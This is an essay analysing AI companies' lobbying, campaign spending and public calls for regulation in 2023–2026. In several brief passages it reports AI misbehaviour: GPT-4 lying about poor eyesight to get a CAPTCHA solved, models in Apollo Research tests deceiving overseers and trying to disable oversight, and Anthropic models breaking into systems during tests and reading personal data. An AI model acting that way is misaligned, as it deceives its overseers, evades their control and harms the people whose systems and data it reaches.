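OpenAI's conduct towards one of the bill's supporters also drew criticism. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home that summer with a subpoena from OpenAI for, among other things, his private messages about SB 53. Kwon replied that the subpoena was part of OpenAI's lawsuit with Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. That explains why OpenAI contacted Encode, but it is less clear why a dispute about OpenAI's corporate structure required messages about a California safety bill. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that the episode did not seem great.

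New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic did not support the bill at that stage. Its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and could bring multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations.

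Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that made it much more like SB 53. She removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI then both spoke well of it and asked Congress for a national law.

So Anthropic backed only the final version of the RAISE Act. Clark's objection to the fines was defensible, but the ban on dangerous releases was also the part of the bill most like the power Anthropic asked Congress to create six months later.

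xAI sued California at the end of 2025 over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law forced it to give up trade secrets and violated its free speech rights. The suit resembles the lawsuits of the 1990s more than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has done about a safety law.

### Stopping the states

The disclosure laws nearly became unenforceable before Newsom or Hochul signed them. In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House suggestions for a national AI plan, asking for federal preemption of state AI laws and proposing that companies voluntarily cooperate with the federal government in return. If Congress had agreed, companies would have been freed from a growing number of state duties without taking on any enforceable federal ones.

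Altman made a similar argument before the Senate Commerce Committee that May, when he opposed government approval of new models. He told the senators that he couldn't see how OpenAI would comply with 50 different sets of rules, and asked for one federal framework with a "light touch". Two weeks later the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, but the bill did not contain a federal framework.

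Small companies made the case for the moratorium most openly. In a letter included in the Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Documents for the Record* (2025), the founders of dozens of AI start-ups counted more than 600 state bills that year and warned that a patchwork of laws would "break startups". They wanted a pause followed quickly by national standards. Engine, a start-up lobbying group, estimated that a new or amended state privacy law costs a start-up $15,000 to $60,000, when a typical young company has about $50,000 a month to spend. State attorneys general, consumer groups and civil-rights organisations objected to overriding state laws.

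None of the 38 documents listed for the hearing is a letter from a frontier AI company, though two trade associations whose members include Google and Meta wrote to the committee. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging senators to adopt the moratorium. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticised the idea at about the same time.

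Amodei was the only head of a leading AI company to campaign against the moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove on 1 July 2025. His opposition could have hurt Anthropic, because the moratorium would have spared it the same compliance work as other companies, and because opposing it annoyed an administration that wanted it passed. But his campaign also helped preserve the state laws that suited Anthropic best, which required what the company already did.

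The companies' positions on preemption have since moved closer but still differ, mainly on what a company would owe the public if Congress overrode the states. OpenAI has fairly consistently asked for national rules in place of state ones. Anthropic accepted limited preemption in June 2026, as part of a federal law with mandatory tests, and by November Amodei wanted states to be free to go further in most areas.

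### The Senate draft

Congress had several chances in 2026 to write the national law that every company said it wanted. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained to Roll Call that it did too little about advanced AI.

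In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms, which Reuters obtained from two aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models.

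This was much closer to what Amodei requested in June than to the light-touch regulation Altman wanted in 2025. Yet OpenAI supported the talks more than any other company, and Anthropic was sceptical. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the bill would let the industry police itself.

Anthropic probably turned against the binding federal bill because of the dispute about testing. A power to block dangerous models achieves little if the companies decide which models count as dangerous. A cynic could say that Anthropic turned against a binding bill just as one became possible, while continuing to ask for a better one that nobody had introduced. But safety groups, which have no models to sell, raised the same objection about testing. Anthropic's own June framework would have allowed authorised private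 testers, so it wasn't objecting to private testing as such.

OpenAI's support is just as hard to interpret. It may have changed its mind about government approval after its agents attacked other companies that summer. It may also have wanted the override of state laws, which it had sought for 18 months, and expected the tests to be easy. Nobody had published a text, so supporting the talks committed OpenAI to very little. OpenAI's position would be much more informative if a bill with government-run tests reached a vote.

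*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the Senate bill as the most likely route to a law that year. On 29 September, the day AI companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was "frustrated" and that the earliest chance would be the short session afterwards.

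The same week, a Republican senator blocked Mark Warner's bill for mandatory safety reviews, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). One objection is enough to stop a bill that a senator tries to pass without a formal vote. The objection shows one Republican's view, and it would be unfair to blame any company for it without evidence that the company asked the senator to object.

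Other bills got no further. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one with audits and incident reports, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal demanded a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter obtained by Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act before its long election recess.

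AI companies haven't had to show whether they would accept a strict federal law, largely because politicians didn't want one. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and in the same post asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's five principles of November met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

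### Influence that leaves no vote

A company's public position on a bill shows only part of its influence. Federal lobbying reports add a little information about how much the company spent and which bills and topics its lobbyists discussed, but they don't have to include which side it took. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic spent about $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million, although it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

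For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture. They asked which companies had influence, how those companies used it, and what a captured policy would look like.

The experts mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. This is nearly the opposite of the charge that companies want heavy rules to keep out start-ups. If the experts are right, what happened to SB 1047 is more worrying than the licence Altman proposed in 2023.

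In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, meaning that companies affect which problems officials work on. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in ten, and companies' control of information in nine. The media and officials' deference to people of high status each came up in seven.

Interviews are good for discovering how influence might work, especially when it happens in private meetings that nobody records. An expert may know, for example, that an official relied on a company for a technical briefing. But the 15 out of 17 figure doesn't measure how much of AI policy agenda-setting explains, or how often it worked when companies tried it. The researchers chose people who knew the subject and may have repeated the same stories to each other, and 17 people can't represent everyone in the field. The interviews also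 took place before the fights over SB 53, the moratorium and the midterm elections.

Agenda-setting is especially hard to judge in Anthropic's case. The company has spent years persuading officials to take catastrophic risks seriously. People who think those risks are real will see this as public education, while people who think they are exaggerated will see a company steering the government towards the problems it is best placed to solve. The interviews can't settle that disagreement, because it depends on whether the risks are real.

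### The money in the midterms

AI companies and their leaders funded both sides of the 2026 election campaign. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Many headlines gave a figure of $250 million, but that includes about $170 million spent by the cryptocurrency industry, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

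Leading the Future, the biggest network of AI super PACs, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. The Brockmans' gifts were personal, although *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the network's super PACs as backed by OpenAI.

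Brockman's political spending is awkward for OpenAI. In November he and Altman published a post asking for shared limits on superintelligence, after Brockman had spent a year funding a campaign for lighter rules. His network's largest target was a legislator whose law OpenAI had by then welcomed, which weakens the defense he might offer, that he wants one national standard and opposes only inconsistent state laws.

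Alex Bores, the legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June 2026. Leading the Future, which wanted light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First, a rival network, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Public First supports stronger rules, and much of its money came from Anthropic. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the network (Anthropic, 2026). It gave another $20 million in July and said that neither donation could go towards electing any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). By the end of June, the group had raised more than $80 million from all its donors, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried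 to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

Anthropic's restriction matters less than it appears to. Suppose a group has $20 million and wants to spend that much on public education and the same amount on candidates. If a company gives it $20 million for education alone, the group can spend its own $20 million on candidates. Public First Action is tied to three super PACs, according to Axios (2026), so Anthropic's gifts could easily have helped those PACs indirectly.

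Anthropic also set up a conventional political committee in April. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that employees would fund it with gifts of up to $5,000 each a year.

The $40 million paid for a campaign for stricter rules, which is consistent with Anthropic's public requests. But it is fairly weak evidence of sincerity because the sum was small for Anthropic, which took in that much in under six hours at its August 2026 revenue rate.

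Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge's analysis of election filings found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race, slightly less than Stan's figures imply. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Public anger about data centres and jobs had made AI money a liability for the candidates it supported.

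Candidates whom either network had supported in close races, especially Republicans, did poorly in November. The table gives some of the main contests, with figures from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
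| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
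| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", so the AI money may have hurt her. But Democrats won control of Congress that day (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and Republicans without AI money lost too. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

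Campaign spending worked better in California, where the legislature writes laws like SB 53. Meta had begun setting up committees for state races in 2025, and the New York Times reported that the company planned to spend $65 million on them nationwide. California Leads, a committee funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million on moderate Democrats running against more left-wing ones. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that almost all the candidates favoured by new technology-backed committees won. According to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026), many were running in safe Democratic districts, where the money decided which Democrat would win.

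In one Assembly primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million in under two months to attack the labour leader Ada Briceño and promote her rival, Mark Pulido. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Pulido advanced from the primary and won in November. These companies and the unions disagreed about more than AI, so the spending doesn't prove that Meta and Google were trying to stop safety laws, but it does give them allies in the Assembly, which will vote on the next such law.

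### Company by company

AI companies have most consistently supported laws about disclosure. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, and OpenAI and Meta accepted it afterwards. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a bill that would have penalized companies for failing to prevent a catastrophe, and Anthropic supported it only after legislators had weakened its enforcement. Congress has never voted on a law that would let officials stop a training run, so nobody knows whether Amodei would still support one after it was amended.

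In the table, "unclear" means that the company took no clear public position of its own.

| Bill | Main effect | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, drafts of 2022–2023 | Strict duties for high-risk AI | Unclear | Sought lighter duties | Sought lighter duties | Unclear | Law in 2024, with separate duties for general-purpose models |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety plans, audits, penalties for catastrophic harm | Sought weaker enforcement, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Vetoed |
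| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | No state enforcement for ten years | Opposed | Sought federal override of state laws | Reportedly lobbied for it | Reportedly lobbied for it | Senate removed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published safety procedures, incident reports | Supported | Sought alternative ways to comply, then welcomed the law | Unclear | Welcomed it after signature | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Similar to SB 53 after amendment | Criticised the strict version, supported the final one | Supported the final version | Unclear | Unclear | Law |
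| Senate Commerce draft, 2026 | Duty of care, power to block releases, override of state laws | Sceptical | Most supportive | Unclear | Unclear | Stalled before anyone published a text |

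## Whether the requests follow danger, politics or money

Altman asked for licences in 2023, argued against government approval in 2025 and wanted limits again in 2026. Amodei asked first for mandatory tests, then for disclosure, and then for a government that could stop his training runs. The evidence of danger, the political mood and the companies' finances also changed over those years, but not always at the same time, so the timing of the requests gives some indication of what drove them.

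### Four predictions

If AI builders ask for rules because they fear the technology, they should ask for stricter ones as evidence of harm grows, even in years when asking earns them nothing or makes them enemies. If they ask for business reasons, they should do so when a harsher law is coming, when they have a lead to protect, or when they are about to sell shares to the public. If the cause is the culture of their field, which changes slowly, differences between companies should last regardless of the news. If the cause is changed circumstances, the same person should take a new position when the situation changes.

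The prediction about share sales is the least precise. A company about to sell shares might ask for rules in order to look responsible and keep rivals out, or it might play down the danger to avoid scaring investors. If both count as evidence of strategy, the prediction can't be tested. A fairer version is that the requests should be strongest before the sale and fade once the company has the money.

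The belief and strategy explanations mostly predict the same requests for 2023 and 2026, because danger, political attention and commercial opportunity rose together in those years. The three did not move together in 2024 and 2025, so those years are more useful for choosing between the two explanations.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In a test before the release, with some human steering, the model persuaded an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have poor eyesight. That was unsettling, but AI had not yet caused large-scale harm. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, left Google that spring to speak freely about the risks. He worried mainly about where the technology was heading.

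New laws looked likely. Italy blocked ChatGPT for most of April over privacy, the European Parliament was extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, and the White House summoned Altman, Amodei and the heads of Google and Microsoft on 4 May. OpenAI was also far ahead of its competitors.

Altman's request for licensing twelve days later therefore fits business strategy, since he had a lead to protect and a law to shape. It also fits a belief that AI was dangerous, if he was reacting to GPT-4's abilities and his own forecasts rather than to actual harm. He had made similar forecasts in 2015. Anthropic is a slightly better test because it had no lead to protect. It had released its first Claude model only that March, yet Amodei asked for mandatory tests in July. He too could have wanted to shape a law he saw coming.

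A share sale can't explain either request, because neither company had announced one. In June 2023 Altman told an audience in Abu Dhabi that he wasn't very interested in listing OpenAI on a stock exchange. He said that once the company developed superintelligence, it would probably make decisions that public investors would find very strange.

### The years when the evidence grew and the requests shrank

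The evidence of danger got much stronger in 2024 and 2025. In December 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that several leading models sometimes deceived their overseers in tests, and some tried to switch off oversight. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make biological weapons. That November the company reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations.

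If requests simply followed evidence, they should have become stricter. Instead Altman dropped the licence, and Amodei asked for little more than disclosure.

Politics had turned against AI regulation. President Trump repealed his predecessor's AI order on his first day back in office, and the next day Altman stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, an enormous data-centre project. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong, cheap model, so OpenAI's lead also looked less secure. If Altman was acting strategically or responding to changed circumstances, he would be expected to turn against government approval at this point. Belief in the danger would lead him to do so only if he had come to think that the government would do more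 harm than good.

Amodei's record in these years is mixed. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) contrasts the company's public opposition to California's SB 1047 with its endorsement of the "far weaker" SB 53. Calling the company's position on SB 1047 "opposition" leaves out Amodei's later letter, which cautiously favoured the amended bill. But Lansing is right that Anthropic gave its clearest support to the milder law, even though its own test results had become more worrying by then. Amodei attributes this to circumstances, saying that disclosure was all he could get.

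He also campaigned against the moratorium on state AI laws, even though the administration wanted it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Circumstances and strategy explain the campaign poorly, because a company that only wanted to avoid trouble would have kept quiet, as most of Anthropic's competitors did. Belief and culture would both explain it, so the episode doesn't help distinguish between them.

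By the end of 2025, the press was reporting that both companies had begun preparing to sell shares. Neither asked for much stricter rules that winter, which is weak evidence against the idea that an upcoming share sale leads companies to ask for regulation.

### July to November 2026

In 2026 the requests followed evidence of danger. Amodei asked for mandatory tests in June, after Claude Mythos Preview showed its hacking ability. He asked for pacing in September, 17 days after METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In November he asked for a government that could stop training.

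Anthropic had also had its own incidents. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company told investors four of its models had got into other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, used it to gain administrator access, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. VandeHei and Allen report that on the day of the November essay, Anthropic also disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group.

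But almost every other possible reason for the requests grew stronger too. Voters wanted regulation, senators were negotiating a bill that could block models, and Anthropic was about to sell shares. The September essay is therefore consistent with sincere belief, strategy or mere adaptation to circumstances.

The companies' replies are more informative because they differed even though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia all knew about the same incidents. Anthropic's Amodei asked for a law, OpenAI's Altman mostly for shared standards, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang for neither. If company culture explained the differences, we would expect a stable order like this, and Anthropic had also asked for more than OpenAI in 2025. But Altman made the strictest request in spring 2023, so the order is newer than the companies' cultures.

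### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. It expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Three months later Altman told Fortune that the sale would not happen in 2026. He said that "given everything happening with safety", this was "an ill-advised moment to go public".

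OpenAI had probably decided to delay its huge share sale before it cited safety, so the delay is a less costly signal than giving up the sale for safety would be. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) notes that the New York Times had reported in June that the company was leaning towards 2027. A main consideration then was SpaceX's share sale, after which the price jumped and quickly fell. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a trillion-dollar valuation. The safety reason appeared eleven weeks after these financial ones.

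OpenAI's later fundraising also gave it a good financial reason to delay going public, whatever its leaders think about safety. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, in September the company wanted to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because too few investors were interested.

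Altman's statement also embarrassed a competitor. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, thought it put pressure on Amodei, who was calling for a slowdown while preparing his own sale. In Altman's favour, he had made nearly the same argument in Abu Dhabi as he made to Fortune, that OpenAI must be free to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business". He had held that view for three years, even when it had no tactical use.

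### Why Anthropic went ahead

Karpf drew the obvious conclusion about Anthropic's sale. Amodei, Karpf wrote, "is not worried enough to delay going public".

Delaying a share sale isn't the same as delaying AI, though. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the company's filing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. Someone who thinks a careful company must stay at the frontier would want the money as badly as someone who only wants to get rich. The planned terms, which Anthropic (2026) published on 10 November, suggest that the sale was mainly meant to raise money for the company, since existing shareholders were selling only about 3% of the shares.

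Public investors will also have less power over Anthropic than over most companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the seven founders together control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Investors may not be able to remove Amodei, but a falling share price would still hurt his staff and make it harder to raise money.

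Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, relayed two cynical arguments that pacing AI development would help the IPO. Slower progress could reduce what Anthropic spends on computing, and anyone who believes the charge of regulatory capture should want to own the company that benefits. The second argument is reasonable, but the first is doubtful. Mills reports that some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, so a slowdown might leave it paying for machines it didn't need.

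The warnings also hurt Anthropic politically. In its IPO filing, the company cautioned that its positions on safety might lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) relays an Axios report that the company had no plans to change its behaviour. Companies list a wide range of risks in such filings, so the warning alone proves little. But the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk that year.

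Two months of talk about slowing down evidently did not ruin Anthropic's share sale, though nobody knows what the price would have been without it. In early November, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) described a valuation well short of the $2 trillion that some people had suggested, during a sell-off in AI shares. Strong demand then pushed the price above the planned range to $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

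The requests didn't fade after the share sale, which contradicts the strict version of the share-sale theory. Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei published his most demanding proposal and announced the six-week training delay. A critic could answer that he waited to announce the delay until investors had paid. The financial motive also remained, because staff could sell only a tenth of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*).

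The theory that AI companies ask for regulation to protect a lead is harder to test. Karpf thought Anthropic was winning in September, but Mowshowitz thinks it had a poor third quarter compared with OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion was up 45% in three months, which counted as disappointing. If Amodei was protecting a lead, he might have softened his requests as it shrank. He made them stricter, but a company losing its lead also has a reason to want everyone to slow down. The theory can explain both softer and stricter requests, so neither is strong evidence for it.

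### One company, two audiences

In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Six weeks later, by Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors in a filing that self-improvement was its core business plan and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. He also found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. Mills called the same filing's risk warnings the most extreme in the history of share sales. The risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, but a section that long can still play down the worst risks.

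The essay and the filing don't quite contradict each other. A company that fears AI self-improvement, but expects to lose if it alone abstains, should ask for a rule that binds everyone, as Amodei did. But he adjusted his emphasis to his readers. In August he answered the charge of regulatory capture by writing that pacing would hurt the frontier companies' business interests. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". Both can be true if the leading companies all earn less but keep their relative positions. Still, someone who read only one of these statements would be misled about what he expected pacing to cost the companies.

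The filing deserves more weight than the essays on some points, because investors can sue over false statements in it. According to Mowshowitz, it indicated that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would wait for the whole industry to join before adopting the other pacing measures. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed training on its own. This is modest evidence that the company believes in the danger, since it went further than it had told investors to expect.

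The table compares the four explanations with the requests in each period.

| Explanation | Spring 2023 | 2024–2025 | July–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the danger | Partial fit: new abilities, little actual harm | Poor for Altman, mixed for Amodei | Good, especially for Amodei |
| Business strategy | Good for OpenAI, weaker for Anthropic | Good for Altman, poor for Amodei's fight over the moratorium | Fits, but would have fitted many other outcomes |
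| Field culture | Poor: Altman asked for the most | Good | Good |
| Changed circumstances | Good | Good for both men's milder requests | Partial: same events, different requests |

The comparison covers only three periods and a handful of executives, and Altman and Amodei dominate it. If Altman had kept asking for licences in 2025, the belief row would fit the evidence much better. The rows also assume that each person has one motive at a time. Amodei could have feared AI throughout but adjusted how much regulation he proposed to suit the politics, which would produce nearly the same table.

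### Four people who worked on both technologies

A few people, including Marc Andreessen, Vint Cerf, Tim Berners-Lee and Eric Schmidt, have had prominent roles in both the internet and AI. These four are hardly typical, but they all left dated statements about both technologies. Comparing each person's statements about the internet with their statements about AI holds the person constant, which comparing Barlow with Amodei can't do.

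**Marc Andreessen** has changed least. He accepted government action against a dominant competitor in the 1990s and has mostly opposed rules for builders since. At Netscape in 1995, he took notes at a meeting where, by his account, Microsoft proposed dividing up the browser market. The Justice Department later used the notes in its antitrust case. In 2014, by then an investor, he told the Washington Post that net neutrality was attractive in theory but hard to combine with continued investment in broadband. In June 2023 he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" and argued that companies of every size should be free to build AI as fast as they could.

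His AI position suits an investor in start-ups, but the belief explanation also predicts it, because he doesn't think the danger is real. His firm had also bought shares in OpenAI by 2023, so he had a stake in a large AI company and wasn't simply defending small ones against it.

**Vint Cerf** asked Congress for a net neutrality law in 2006. In May 2012 he argued in the New York Times against giving a United Nations agency more power over the internet. He was working for Google both times, and Google wanted the same things. In February 2023 he warned investors at a conference in California not to rush money into chatbots just because they were exciting, and said that engineers like himself should be responsible for taming the technology. He didn't ask for a law. His warning resembles the internet engineers' old habit of treating safety as their own job, and doesn't suggest that AI had changed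 his general view of government.

**Tim Berners-Lee** has moved further towards regulation. In the mid-1990s he directed the consortium that developed PICS, a labelling system meant to make censorship unnecessary. In June 2006 he asked Congress to protect net neutrality, noting that he hadn't needed permission to invent the web. By March 2018 he was suggesting that a legal or regulatory framework might help where companies' profits conflicted with the public good. In September 2025 he wrote in the Guardian that governments had been too slow to act on digital technology, and called for an international non-profit body like CERN to lead AI research.

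Most of this change came before ChatGPT, and Berners-Lee attributed much of his concern to what large platforms had done to the web. Changed circumstances therefore explain his record better than a special fear of AI does. He also co-founded Inrupt, which sells technology that gives people control of their data, so some rules for large platforms would help his business.

Eric Schmidt ran Google when it campaigned for net neutrality in 2006. In August 2010 he and the head of the telephone company Verizon proposed rules that would have exempted mobile networks from most net neutrality obligations. By then Verizon was selling many phones with Google's Android software, so this is one of the clearest cases of a company changing its position after its business changed. At a forum in Paris in 2011, Schmidt advised governments to look for technological solutions before regulatory ones.

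Schmidt took a similar view of AI at first. In May 2023 he told NBC that nobody in government could get the rules right, so the industry should set reasonable boundaries and the government could build regulation around them afterwards. In December 2024 he told ABC that once systems could improve themselves, people should think seriously about unplugging them. Two months later he told the BBC that governments needed to understand what companies were doing and keep an eye on them, though he still warned against too much regulation. His views shifted as his worry grew, as we would expect if he believed in the danger. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, so he would have had both financial and safety reasons to favour oversight that the leading companies could accept.

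None of the four went from opposing internet rules on principle to demanding strict ones for AI. Andreessen and Schmidt are the most useful pair to compare, because both were technology executives in the 1990s and became wealthy investors in AI. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the one who sees more danger also favors more oversight. That is what one would expect if beliefs about danger shaped views on regulation, but a person who dislikes regulation may also find it easier to conclude that AI poses no danger that needs regulating.
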